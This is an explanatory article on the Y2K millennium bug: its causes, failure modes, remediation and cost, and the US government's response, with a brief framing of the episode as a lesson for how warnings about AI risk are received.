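# The year 2000 computer bug as a lesson for warnings about AI

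## The two-digit year and how it made programs fail

The year 2000 computer problem (Y2K, or the millennium bug) was a fault in programs that stored years as two digits and so confused 2000 with 1900. Governments and companies spent the late 1990s finding and correcting such programs, at a cost commonly estimated in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The rollover, the change of date from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000, then passed with few serious failures. Many people took this as proof that the alarm had been false, while many of the engineers who had done the repairs thought it proved their work had succeeded. The outcome fits both accounts, which makes Y2K a good test case for how anyone can tell whether a warning was right if people heed it and nothing happens.

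Nobody can observe what would have happened without the precautions. Successful precautions remove the visible evidence that they were needed, so the danger looks exaggerated afterwards. This is called the preparedness paradox. A person who gave the warning may then be in a credibility trap, disbelieved next time because people heeded the last warning and nothing happened. The same ambiguity could also help a forecaster who had been too gloomy. A few months before the rollover, the journalist James Fallows wrote in The New York Review of Books that if January went well, the alarmists could always explain that they had saved the world.

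An AI risk warning is a public claim that AI systems could cause severe harm, from large cyberattacks to loss of human control, unless somebody acts. As with Y2K, acting on the warning means doing expensive work before a harm that most people cannot see coming. The memory of Y2K already affects how people hear such warnings. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, complained that people now cite the episode as a reason to ignore experts on other subjects, including climate change. Thomas ran Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so he has a stake in how it is remembered. The historian Zachary Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, compares Y2K with AI less because of doomsday than because computers had become part of power, banking and telephone systems by the 1990s, as AI is becoming part of them now. The comparison has limits, since Y2K had a fixed date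 and a cause that anyone can work out on paper.

### Why programmers left out the century

Money came first. Fallows reckons that random-access memory, which holds the program and data a computer is working on, cost about a million times as much per unit in 1960 as in 1999. Businesses had also been feeding their records into machines on punched cards with eighty columns, one character to a column. On a card with three dates, dropping the "19" from each saved six columns, or 7.5 per cent of the card. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself and had been proud of the space he squeezed out of them. One economist whom Fallows mentions even argued that two digits would have been the rational choice for someone who foresaw the whole repair bill, because the early savings compounded. (At 7 per cent a year,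 a dollar saved in 1960 grows to about 15 dollars by 2000.)

Two-digit years stayed in use even after memory became cheap. Widening a date field in a payroll or reservations database changes the database's structure, so every other program that reads it has to change too. A company whose systems ran well had little reason to do this work. Habit also played a part, and programmers were still putting two-digit years into new software well into the 1990s.

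Official standards allowed the two-digit year. The US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, issued *FIPS PUB 4, Calendar Date* (1968) for data passing between federal agencies, and encouraged agencies to use it internally where it helped. Loeb quotes its rule that a date should take up six positions, with a longer year allowed where the information covered more than one century. In *Y2K*, an article for Time magazine, Chris Taylor (1999) blames Pentagon pressure for the bureau's decision. He also blames IBM, whose very successful System/360 computers had kept the two-digit year in 1964.

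The industry's own draft standard, American National Standards Committee X3's *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange*, appeared for public comment in January 1970. It made two-digit years the rule, so that 1 July 1967 became 670701, but allowed 19670701 where an application needed it. The final version, ANSI X3.30-1971, seems to have reversed this, since the wording that Loeb quotes treats four digits as the full form, which users may truncate. Loeb nevertheless reads both American standards as specifying six-digit dates, and programmers went on writing dates that way. The international draft of the same period was stricter. It specified four digits and permitted two only where leaving out the century could cause no confusion.

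### What the subtraction did

For a person born in 1950, a program with two-digit years calculates the age in 1999 as 99 - 50 = 49, which is right, but in 2000 it gets 00 - 50 = -50. Comparisons also go wrong, because 00 is smaller than 99 and so every event in 2000 seems to come before every event in 1999. Programs constantly compare values and act on the result, so the error could turn up almost anywhere a program used a date.

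What happened next depended on the code that received the bad number, and Loeb stresses how hard this was to predict for any particular system. One possibility was a crash. Jeanne Sheldon, who was in charge of Y2K compliance for Microsoft's Office software, gave Fallows the example of an assembly line whose controller measures speed as items divided by elapsed time. If the elapsed time becomes negative, the line stops. (Switching the controller off and on again would cure it, since every later reading would then fall in year 00.)

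A program could also keep running but refuse a valid transaction. In 1998, a shop's card terminal that read an expiry year of 00 as 1900 would reject the card as 98 years out of date. The British retailer Marks and Spencer is said to have turned away a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900 and treated the tins as nearly ninety years old.

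The third result was a wrong answer that nobody noticed. Suppose a program calculates ages in 2000 and stores them in a field with no room for a minus sign. For someone born in 1950, it calculates 0 - 50 = -50 and stores 50, which happens to be correct. For someone born in 1960, it stores 60, a believable age, when the true age is 40. Absurd answers were safer because people caught them. In 1992 a school in Winona, in the United States, invited Mary Bandar to join a class of four-year-olds. She was born in 1888 and was 104, but subtracting the two-digit years gave 92 - 88 = 4.

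Thomas describes a similar silent error in personal computers whose clock chip moved on to year 00 but left the separately stored century at 19. The operating system, DOS, accepted no date before 1980, so at the next start it reset the date to a day in 1980. New files were then dated 1980, went to the front of any list in date order, and could drop out of later processing without an error message.

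Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* reports that a consultancy tested 4,000 popular PC packages and found that 64.2 per cent could produce what it called "non-compliant results". That category ranged from programs that would not work at all after 1999 to programs that made occasional mistakes. It also included packages that accepted a four-digit year on the screen but handled it as two digits internally, which a user would have had little chance of noticing. The percentage therefore gives a fair idea of how common the fault was, but almost no idea of how much harm it would have done.

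### The leap year, and failures that came early

Programs could also mishandle the leap year in 2000, partly because many programmers only half remembered the rule. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 1900 had 365 days and 2000 had 366. A programmer who checked only for divisibility by 4 got 2000 right by luck, while one who also excluded every year divisible by 100 got it wrong. A program that took 00 to mean 1900 could apply the whole rule correctly and still reject 29 February 2000, or 31 December, the 366th day of that year.

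The extra day in a leap year could also cause damage. Thomas quotes a case from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations set up in 1999. On 31 December 1996, the control system of an aluminium plant subtracted the number of the day, 366, from 366. The program expected a positive number but got zero, and it shut the plant down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time to override the system by hand.

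Many date faults appeared before 2000, because programs process future dates. *Y2K: Myths v Reality* (1999), a chartered engineer's article for SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, explains this with two quantities. A system's "horizon" is how far ahead it has to process dates. Its "longevity" is the longest life its makers could reasonably expect it to have. Pension and mortgage software had a horizon of decades, so it had needed to handle years after 1999 since the 1950s and 1960s. A system installed after 1985 with a three-year horizon and a twelve-year longevity also needed to handle them.

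Payment card systems had to handle dates a few years ahead. In 1996 the Visa network told its member banks not to issue cards with expiry dates later than December 1999, and it lifted the ban late in 1997 after work on its software. When the first cards marked 00 came into use early in 1998, shops reported scattered problems. Airlines took bookings 330 days ahead, so their systems had to handle dates in 2000 from early 1999. Some British card terminals handled dates only four working days ahead, and these began rejecting cards in the last days of December 1999.

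Some programmers had also given special meanings to particular years. A 99 in the year field might mark the last record in a file, and a 00 might mark a record to ignore. Programs that used these codes could misread genuine data as soon as 1999 began.

### Why embedded systems were harder to assess

An embedded system is a computer chip and its program built into equipment such as a pump, a lift or a medical device. A company's staff could search its business software for dates if they still had the source code, though many companies lacked the latest version. But the owner of a pump controller often had no program to read. Thomas singles out programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run production lines and safety shutdowns. Their operating systems were usually proprietary, their control programs were often undocumented, and the devices attached to them sometimes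 had their own clocks.

It was also hard to tell from outside which equipment depended on the date. Car engines and aircraft systems mostly count hours of running time and don't track the year. But lifts may store dates for maintenance, and Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its plants in 1997, most of the manufacturing machinery kept working, but the security system would not let anyone in or out.

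Estimates of the total were correspondingly loose. Thomas cites a British government report that put the world's embedded systems at about 7 billion in 1996, and research from 1997 in which about 5 per cent failed compliance tests, rising to between 50 and 80 per cent in more sophisticated equipment. Fallows put the number of chips at 50 billion and said 1 to 2 per cent of devices were likely to have a calendar function that could produce errors. At the 5 per cent rate, Thomas's figures give 350 million faulty systems. Fallows's give between 500 million and a billion, but that is a count of chips rather than systems.

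The food company Kraft tested 832 logic controllers in its factories and found that about 83 used dates in some way. Of those, 4 per cent, or roughly three controllers, had a fault. But Kraft classed all of them as critical to safety and quality, and it could not tell which three were faulty without checking every controller. A spare controller of the same design offered no protection, because it would fail at the same moment.

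### Warnings from Bemer to de Jager

Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist who helped create the business programming language COBOL, is usually credited with the first published warning. His *What's the Date?* (1971), in the Honeywell Computer Journal, is mainly about writing dates in the order year, month, day, and never mentions the year 2000. The warning is a brief note near the end, where Bemer writes that the new American standard lets users cut the year to two digits, or even one, and that "extreme caution should be exercised" in doing so for mechanical processing.

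According to Taylor's chronology, Bemer and 47 colleagues lobbied for four-digit years from 1960. That may well be true, though Taylor was writing in 1999, when Bemer was an officer of his own Y2K software company. But the papers filed with Committee X3's proposal include an instruction Bemer drafted in July 1970 for his employer, General Electric, on converting its date fields. In it he specified YYMMDD, with a two-digit year, for storage inside the machine, because it made sorting easier and because federal rules were coming. A manager who read Bemer in 1971 would not have learned that programs would fail in 2000.

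In his 1979 Interface Age article "Time and the Computer", which Loeb quotes, Bemer warned that if people dropped the first two digits "the program may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000". According to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers*, this article had a much wider circulation than his first. It had very little effect, and Bemer retired in 1982.

Peter de Jager, a Canadian, came across the problem in 1977 as a new computer operator at IBM. According to Taylor, de Jager typed 77 as the year while starting up a banking system, wondered whether the system kept track of the century, and told his manager, who laughed. De Jager later told the Dutch magazine Computable that everyone in the business knew about the problem. They said little because they assumed the programs of the day would be gone long before 2000.

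On 6 September 1993 the trade paper Computerworld published Peter de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000". He compared the computing profession to a driver who can see a crash coming but can no longer avoid it, and he put the cost in the billions of dollars. He considered the date fault half of the problem, and computer people's reluctance to deal with it the other, more important half.

That reluctance made sense for each manager who shared it. Repairs cost money now and added nothing that a customer would notice, and a successor would probably have to deal with the failure. "We won't be around then" was a standing joke at conferences, de Jager told Taylor. People also sincerely believed that old programs would soon be replaced. Greenspan said it had never entered his mind that his would last more than a few years. SCL's engineer rejected this defence. He wrote that programs had long commonly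 lasted well over ten years, and that any competent programmer could have handled the century correctly in one or two lines of code, even with two-digit data. His argument is hard to answer for software from the late 1980s onwards, but it is less fair to someone who was saving card columns in 1962.

By the mid-1990s, ignorance was no longer the main obstacle, at least among technical staff. Thomas cites a May 1995 survey of 535 British public and private organisations, which found that 70 per cent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15 per cent of senior managers, who controlled the budgets. Only 8 per cent of the organisations had fully audited their systems.

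## How the repairs were done and what they cost

Remediation meant finding, correcting, replacing and testing systems that would mishandle dates after 1999. The first step was a full audit, which only 8 per cent of those British organisations had finished in 1995. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, set out the usual order of work in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies. An agency had to make its senior managers aware of the problem, list and rank its systems, convert or replace the important ones, test them, and put them back into service. The work was difficult because there were so many programs and the deadline was fixed, not because any step was technically hard.

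### Listing and ranking the systems

For each system, the inventory had to show what it was for, who owned it, which other systems it exchanged data with, and whether anyone still had the source code. Thomas spoke to 60 IT directors from a single group in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. None was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Typically, programmers had kept corrected versions in their own directories, documented nothing, and since left. Embedded systems made the inventory much longer. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms.

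GAO warned that agencies might not have the time or the people to repair every system. It told them to rank systems by how badly a failure would hurt their main work and how soon it would happen. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 main federal departments and agencies had completed this assessment, though GAO wanted repairs finished by the middle of 1998. The other 12 accounted for about 70 per cent of the expected federal cost.

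Companies made similar choices. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a report for the US Commerce Department, describes firms that put off much of their non-critical work until the last minute or until 2000. Waiting had an advantage, because a fault is much cheaper to find once it has caused a failure. This policy, known as fix on failure, suited devices that staff could restart, but it was useless where a single failure could do permanent damage. One survey found that about 10 per cent of businesses used it for equipment with embedded chips.

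Progress reports on this work could mislead. Stuart Umpleby, a management researcher at George Washington University, relays one consultant's account of how managers reported repairs. A manager with ten systems to repair, for example, would often report six as "done" after signing a contract for them, although nobody had started work.

### Date expansion, windowing and replacement

In January 1997 the British standards body BSI published four rules for software that handled dates. One required every date either to state its century or to follow an unambiguous rule for working it out, so programmers could repair a system by either method.

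Date expansion changes stored years from two digits to four, so that 990704 becomes 19990704. Thomas considers it the best repair, because nobody can misread the result and the software is easy to maintain afterwards. It was also expensive, because a company had to change its own data and programs and coordinate with every company it exchanged dates with. Partners rarely finished at the same time, so GAO told agencies to build "bridges", small programs that converted incoming dates from one format to the other.

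Windowing leaves the two-digit years alone and adds a cut-off that decides which century each belongs to. With a cut-off of 30, a program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999:

| Stored year | Year intended | Year the program reads |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1999 | 1999 |
| 02 | 2002 | 2002 |
| 50 | 1950 | 1950 |
| 25 | 1925 | 2025 |
| 30 | 2030 | 1930 |

The first three rows show why the method worked. The program now reads a card's expiry year of 02 as 2002, which is after 1999, and it calculates the age of a person born in 1950 as 2000 - 1950 = 50 in the year 2000. But for someone born in 1925 it calculates 2000 - 2025 = -25. Lowering the cut-off to 20 would correct that birth year, but the window would then end in 2019 instead of 2029, because two digits can only distinguish a hundred years.

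Windowing was therefore a good repair for data that spanned much less than a century. Some makers of personal computers put a cut-off of 80 into their start-up software. DOS already rejected dates before 1980, so they lost nothing, and the rule will work until the end of 2079.

For other systems, windowing postponed the problem. On 1 January 2030, a program with a cut-off of 30 will read the current year as 1930 and calculate the age of a person born in 1950 as 1930 - 1950 = -20, which is the same fault that windowing was meant to fix. Programs that handle future dates reach the limit sooner. A 30-year mortgage signed in 2000 ends in 2030, so a lender could not have used this window even in 2000.

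Some programmers used a sliding window, which moves with the current date. This avoids a sudden failure on a fixed day, but it changes the meaning of old records. A window that covers 1930 to 2029 in the year 2000 covers 1931 to 2030 a year later, so the program then reads a birth year stored as 30 as 2030 instead of 1930.

Thomas gives two other drawbacks of windowing. It needed many small changes scattered through a program, and programmers could easily miss one. Connected systems also had to use the same cut-off. If a company with a cut-off of 30 sent the year 25, meaning 2025, to a company with a cut-off of 20, the second company's system would read it as 1925. Even so, windowing was cheaper than date expansion and simpler to test. Thomas points out that nobody knows how many windowed systems are still running.

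Replacement meant buying or building a new system instead of correcting the old one. Suppliers and consultants often recommended it because it earned them more profit. Customers also liked getting something new for their money, but most of them could not resist adding features. The projects then overran, as IT projects often do, and because the deadline was fixed, companies cut the testing short.

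In 1996 the usual estimate for correcting old code was $1 to $2 per line of mainframe business software, and forecasters expected more than $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. According to Thomas, the price instead fell to a few pennies per line because automated tools became very good at finding and correcting dates. Companies and countries that had started late could then catch up cheaply. Before any such saving, the job could be large. The US railway company Union Pacific, for example, estimated that converting its 7,000 COBOL programs, which had 12 million lines in total, would take 200,000 hours, or a hundred people working for a year. At the 1996 price, the bill would have been $12 million to $24 million.

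### Testing with the clock set forward

Changing the code was usually the smaller part of the job. GAO expected testing to take agencies more than a year and to use over half of their Y2K resources and budget. Brown and Campbell cite experts who put testing at up to half of the total cost. Both figures are estimates. Testing needed so much effort because any change to a large program can introduce a new fault, and some specialists found that 5 to 10 per cent of repaired software was still defective after extensive checks.

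Nextgov's *GAO circulates draft Y2K testing guide* (1998) reports that GAO advised agencies to set up the equipment, then test each piece of software alone, several pieces together, the complete system, and finally the whole chain of systems from end to end. Testers set clocks forward to see how the software would behave in 2000. They also repeated ordinary calculations with dates in the 1990s to check that the repair had not introduced new errors.

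Testing on the machines that ran the business could mix transactions from a simulated January 2000 with real ones, so GAO advised agencies to set up a separate test facility with copies of their databases. Computerworld's *Will Year 2000 Projects Pass the Test?* describes a cheaper arrangement, in which a company divided its mainframe so that one part behaved like a separate computer. Tools that showed which parts of a system contained dates could also reduce the work. If only 20 of 100 modules contained dates, the other 80 needed no date test.

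GAO estimated that formal tests generally uncover 80 to 90 per cent of software errors and that the rest turn up in use. It wanted agencies to finish by the autumn of 1999 so that they had some time to find the remaining errors.

### Faults that testers found before 2000

Tests on unrepaired systems are the most direct evidence of what would have happened without the precautions. In mid-1998, a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting them to run normally. The computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Shutting down is a safe way for a reactor to fail, but it stops the reactor from supplying electricity. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have caused ships to lose steering control and would have disabled systems for detecting and controlling fires. Thomas took both cases from a website that collected Y2K faults, so they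 are second-hand.

Thomas has a stronger source for the Rapier, a British anti-aircraft missile system. The Times reported in December 1998 that the Ministry of Defence had admitted to a date fault in the field equipment that activates the missiles. Left uncorrected, the fault would have made the system inoperable. Consultants who worked for Thomas told him that they had found an error on BP Exploration's oil platforms that would have caused significant disruption, and that BP had said this one discovery justified its whole Y2K programme. He does not describe the error.

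New installations had faults too. The Millennium Dome in London was built for the celebrations of 2000. The head of its Y2K project told Thomas that when staff set its clock to 23:55 on 31 December 1999 and let it pass midnight, error messages scrolled off the screen faster than anyone could read them. At Chrysler, the test that locked people in and out of the plant also disabled the time clocks, so the company could not have paid its staff.

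Dramatic cases like these show that serious faults existed, but not what share of systems had them. At Kraft, roughly three of 832 controllers were faulty. Visa found that about 10 per cent of card terminals could not handle expiry dates after 1999, which affected 1.3 million outlets worldwide. Audits of 100,000 personal computers in Britain in 1998 found that 25 per cent could not handle the rollover and that 46 per cent would need some intervention. For many of those computers, this meant setting the date correctly once.

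Some companies found fewer problems than they had feared. Ford concluded that its cars had no hidden date problems, even though it had used embedded chips widely since the 1980s. Brown and Campbell report that tests at some power stations revealed faults that could have forced a shutdown, but they saw little threat to the national supply because many stations had manual and electromechanical backups and the grids had plenty of spare capacity in January. By March 1999, the International Y2K Cooperation Center knew of only a few significant failures in use, but many devices had failed in testing. It expected catastrophic shutdowns or runaway machinery if many of those devices went unrepaired.

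The failed tests show that there were faults to find, but they don't show how long an outage would have lasted or how far it would have spread. A controller that stopped at midnight, for example, might have been running again by morning.

### Joint tests and contingency plans

A bank that had corrected all its own programs could still get into trouble if another bank sent it a wrong date, so banks tested their systems together. Thai banks did so in February 1999, 20 Brazilian banks followed in April, and at least 190 banks in 19 other countries held a joint test in June. Brown and Campbell describe a series of cross-border tests with 34 payment systems and 500 financial institutions, which a committee at the Bank for International Settlements coordinated. They call the tests highly successful and strong evidence that payment systems would not cause instability at the rollover. The banks had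 already done much of their repair work by then, so the results are better evidence of the quality of the repairs than of how serious the original faults had been.

In April 1999, more than 200 power organisations in North America took part in the electricity industry's best-known exercise, a drill that simulated the loss of their telecommunications connections. They practised running the grid without those connections, but the drill did not test whether their own software handled dates correctly.

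Large joint tests were less common than one might expect, because every participant had to finish its own repairs first, competitors had to cooperate, and few companies could take a working system out of service. Many businesses found it too expensive to trace faults among their suppliers and customers, so they planned for failures instead.

GAO wanted contingency plans even from agencies that expected to finish on time. Nextgov's *GAO offers guidelines for contingency plans* (1998) quotes Joel Willemssen, who led this work at GAO, as saying there was "no 100 percent guarantee" that repairs and tests would be free of problems. Mainelli explains why in *Y2K In 1999*. A bridge at 90 per cent of its intended strength will still carry most traffic, but a program with 90 per cent of its faults fixed may still fail completely because of one bad line. Writing in February 1999, he thought it was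 probably too late for small and medium-sized businesses to start direct repairs. They could still arrange temporary bookkeepers, other premises, or stocks of food and fuel.

The simplest precaution was to switch equipment off. A device that measured elapsed time, such as an assembly-line controller, was safe if it was off at midnight. Umpleby writes that staff shut down a lot of equipment for the rollover, and counts this among the reasons organisations that started late did so well. Japan planned to have 100,000 computer staff on call that night.

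### What the work cost

The worldwide cost usually quoted is an estimate of $300 billion to $600 billion from Gartner, a technology research company. *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K* (Daly, 2026), an article in Global Finance magazine, repeats the range but does not explain how Gartner arrived at it. Thomas gives $300 billion to $500 billion and admits that this is "not well evidenced". Mainelli had seen forecasts from $860 billion to several trillion, not counting the cost of any disasters. He calls the $860 billion figure fairly well researched but does not name the researchers. None of these worldwide estimates comes with a count of money actually spent, and the highest is several times the lowest.

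The American figures are better. In November 1999, Brown and Campbell used two separate estimates to put US spending from 1995 to 2001 at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. They were confident that the total would reach at least $50 billion and thought it unlikely to pass $150 billion.

Analysts at the Federal Reserve used the reports that listed companies file with the US financial regulator. For 1998 to 2000, they arrived at $50 billion for private business, $10 billion for the federal government and $5 billion for state and local governments. They thought the business figure was probably low. The market research company IDC instead surveyed 1,145 North American companies and 1,043 small businesses early in 1999, and updated its results that October. It estimated a total of $114 billion:

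| | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US spending ($ billion) | 4.6 | 15.5 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 5.2 | 0.6 |

For the three years that both estimates cover, IDC's figures add up to $66 billion and the Federal Reserve's to $65 billion. This agreement is reassuring because one estimate came from surveys and the other mainly from company accounts. However, they didn't cover exactly the same costs, and IDC left out legal fees and chips in equipment other than computers, so the full cost was probably somewhat higher than its total.

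IDC's table also mixes past spending with forecasts. Companies had already spent the $79.3 billion total for the years up to 1998 when they answered the survey, but the other $34.7 billion was at least partly a prediction. A later IDC estimate, which the International Y2K Cooperation Center published in February 2000, put United States spending in 1999 alone at $34 billion, about $5 billion more than the table did. These figures are therefore unlikely to be accurate to a tenth of a billion dollars.

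Cost forecasts could be too low or too high. The US government estimated in 1997 that repairing its own systems would cost $2.3 billion. According to Umpleby, the estimate rose to $8.3 billion by early 1999 and $10 billion by the end of that year, because agencies kept finding more to repair as they assessed them. Over the same period, the price of repairing each line of code was falling, so multiplying the number of lines in the world's software by the expected price of $4 a line would have given far too high a total.

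The additional cost of Y2K was lower than the recorded totals, though nobody seems to know by how much. Brown and Campbell acknowledge that companies often found it hard to separate Y2K work from normal maintenance and upgrades, and that some of the money went on new systems they would have bought eventually. If a company replaced a $10 million system in 1999 instead of 2002, its Y2K budget might show the full $10 million. At an interest rate of 7 per cent, however, buying three years early cost only about $1.8 million, and the company had the use of the new system for those three years. Other spending was extra but bought no protection. Thomas recalls suppliers who forced customers to upgrade by refusing to certify equipment that had never contained a clock.

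Gartner's range is roughly $600 billion to $1.1 trillion in today's money, according to Daly, who credits the conversion to *Quantum Threat* (2026), a report from Citigroup's research arm, Citi Institute. At the same rate, the Commerce Department's $100 billion for the United States would be between $180 billion and $200 billion.

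## What governments did in the United States, Britain and internationally

Private companies did most of this spending, and governments could order very few of them to do it. The American president could give orders to federal departments, and regulators could press the industries they already supervised, such as banking. Officials could only try to persuade everyone else, including small businesses and foreign governments.

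*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, explained why nobody tried to regulate the whole economy. There was too little time to do so, except in industries that already had strict regulators, such as finance. Small chemical producers were among those that did not. Published information about who was ready also went out of date almost immediately.

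Brown and Campbell pointed out that a company deciding for itself weighs the cost of repairs only against its own losses, although a long failure at an electricity or telephone company would also hurt people who had no say in its repair budget. They thought this justified close public scrutiny. But they also saw a moral hazard, because companies that expected the government to soften the damage would have less reason to prevent it. American officials therefore kept insisting that every organisation was responsible for its own systems.

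### Measuring the progress of federal agencies

The House subcommittee on government management, chaired by Stephen Horn, a California Republican, held the first congressional hearing on Y2K in April 1996. According to Loeb, several witnesses already described the problem as a threat to infrastructure such as water, power, telephones and finance. Congressional committees went on to hold more than 100 hearings within four years.

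Horn's subcommittee periodically graded each agency on a report card, which could embarrass the people in charge. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of the lessons of Y2K, quotes the Department of Energy as saying that such visible measures got the attention of senior managers.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, had more direct power. From May 1997 it made the main departments report every quarter on their "mission-critical" systems, the ones they could not do their main work without. The share that agencies reported as ready rose as follows:

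| Date of report | Mission-critical systems ready |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| February 1999 | 79% |
| Spring 1999 | 93% |
| November 1999 | 99% |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

President Clinton had set March 1999 as the deadline for full compliance. The government missed it, according to the spring figure from the Office of Management and Budget, but still had more than half a year to deal with the remaining 7 per cent.

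These percentages had weaknesses. Agencies reported their own progress and decided which of their systems were critical. A small system counted as much as one that paid millions of people. Auditors provided some check on the claims. At the Defense Department alone, the inspector general and the armed services' internal auditors issued more than 200 reports on Y2K.

A pension or benefit payment could fail even if every federal computer was ready, because the money often also passed through a state's computers. In March 1999 OMB therefore chose 42 "high-impact" programmes, later 43, including food stamps and Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people. States ran ten of them. According to GAO, OMB asked each programme's lead agency to announce by the autumn whether the programme worked from end to end. This was a better measure than the percentage of systems that were ready, because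 it was about whether people would get the service.

Nextgov's *Clinton speaks out on Y2K* (1998) reports that OMB had named six agencies as far behind on Y2K, including the Defense Department. In August 1998 the defence secretary told his senior staff to treat Y2K as a major threat to military readiness. The department later called this instruction the turning point. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, was in worse shape. In January 1998 GAO found that the FAA had no central Y2K management, no complete list of its critical systems and no schedule for repairing them. The FAA then set up a strong programme office, and by September 1999 GAO thought its progress was excellent.

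Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funding in October 1998, including $1.1 billion for defence. OMB reviewed each request, and Congress then had 15 days to consider it. The Treasury told GAO that it could not have got some of its critical systems ready without this money. Staff were also scarce, so the government let agencies rehire retired programmers without the usual cut in their pay or pensions, and offer allowances of up to 25 per cent of salary to people who might leave.

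In December 1999, OMB put the total federal cost for 1996 to 2000 at $8.4 billion, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999). This is lower than Umpleby's figure for the end of that year but more than three times the government's first estimate.

### Putting pressure on private companies

President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998 through *Executive Order 13073*. Its chairman, John Koskinen, had been OMB's deputy director for management until July 1997. He oversaw the federal work, coordinated it with the states, and tried to get businesses and other governments to act.

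Koskinen had no general power over private companies, so he worked through their trade associations. On GAO's advice, the Council organised its work by industry. It set up more than 25 working groups, each under one or more federal agencies, and these groups dealt with over 250 organisations. The Department of Energy, for example, worked with the North American Electric Reliability Council, which monitored the power companies. The associations surveyed their members, and Koskinen's Council published the results in quarterly assessments.

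This gave the public far more information than it would otherwise have had, but most of it came from industries describing themselves. Government Executive's *The Millennium Spin* (1999) notes that official Y2K material often contained phrases such as "industry representatives say". Don Meyer, a spokesman for the Senate committee, had a rule of thumb that the less willing an industry was to discuss its progress, the more reason there was to worry. A better check developed when industries began to assess each other. Banks looked into telephone companies, telephone companies looked into power companies, and power companies looked into both. Banks had good reason to be strict, because a telephone failure would put them in trouble too.

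The Senate voted unanimously on 2 April 1998 to set up its special committee, with the Republican Robert Bennett as chairman and the Democrat Christopher Dodd as vice-chairman. The committee could recommend laws but had no legislative authority. It held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters asking public and private organisations how prepared they were. The committee believed that its letters to companies helped to move responsibility for Y2K from technical staff to top managers. It was judging its own work, but its view is consistent with the British survey of 1995, which found a gap in awareness between the two groups.

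Officials could push harder in finance. Early in 1997, Bennett and Senator Alfonse D'Amato wrote twice to the six federal agencies that regulated financial institutions. According to the Senate committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the senators asked about the agencies' own computers and the industries they supervised, and the answers worried Bennett enough that he held a hearing that July. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, later reminded listed companies that its anti-fraud rules covered what they told investors about Y2K. It also took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness.

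This activity did not produce a reliable forecast. In a February 1999 letter, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) described itself as one of the best-informed bodies in existence. It admitted that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January 2000, writing that "the data simply does not exist."

### Two laws on sharing information and being sued

The President's Council said in its final report, which GAO cites, that legal risks had made cooperation almost unthinkable for many companies. If an electricity company tested a controller and found that it would fail in 2000, other companies with the same controller needed to know. But the manufacturer might sue if the test turned out to be wrong, and competitors who worked on the problem together might break the antitrust laws. Companies also worried about liability for anything they said about their own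 readiness.

In July 1998 the Justice Department stated that competitors could share Y2K solutions without violating antitrust law. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act followed on 19 October. It limited companies' liability for statements about Y2K made in good faith, even inaccurate ones, and gave some protection from antitrust claims. The act covered what companies said, so it did not excuse a supplier whose equipment broke down.

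The Council thought the act had led companies to disclose more. Several large telecommunications companies offered to share what they knew with smaller ones. Leaders of the power industry held regional conferences for local distributors, where they discussed the faults they had found, especially in embedded chips, and how to test for them. This probably prevented a good deal of duplicated work, although some of the sharing might have happened anyway as the deadline approached.

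The Y2K Act of 20 July 1999 dealt with lawsuits over Y2K failures. *Calm, Prudence on Y2K*, published in The Christian Science Monitor shortly before Clinton signed the bill, reported that it would give a company 90 days to fix a computer that broke down because of Y2K. The bill also encouraged mediation, capped punitive damages for small businesses and limited class actions, in which many customers sue together.

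Supporters of the act argued that companies should spend the remaining months on repairs instead of preparing for court. The argument against it is the moral hazard Brown and Campbell describe: a company that expects to pay less for a failure has less reason to prevent one. The act came too late for either effect to be very large, because American organisations had done more than two-thirds of their spending by the end of 1998, according to IDC.

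### Warning people without frightening them

Officials had to alarm business owners who had done nothing about the bug, but without frightening households into emptying their bank accounts. Clinton tried to do both in a speech at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington on 14 July 1998. The official text, *Remarks on the Year 2000 Conversion Computer Problem* (Clinton, 1998), lists possible consequences ranging from a credit card that doesn't work at the supermarket to failures of electricity, telephones and air travel.

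Clinton illustrated the scale of the work with Chase Manhattan, a bank that had to check 200 million lines of code and 70,000 desktop computers. He also cited a survey in which roughly half of the small businesses that knew about the problem intended to do nothing. He asked businesses to get their own systems ready, share what they learned, and tell customers honestly how they were doing. The request for honesty was partly meant to prevent panic, since Clinton argued that people who believed they were hearing the full story would be less likely to do things that damaged the economy. "It is important that we act and not be in denial," he said, adding that it was also very important not to overreact.

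By 1999 the government was advising households to prepare as they would for a winter storm. The advice was to have enough food, bottled water and medicine for several days, some extra cash, a car tank more than half full, blankets, torches and spare batteries, and another way to cook or somewhere warm to go.

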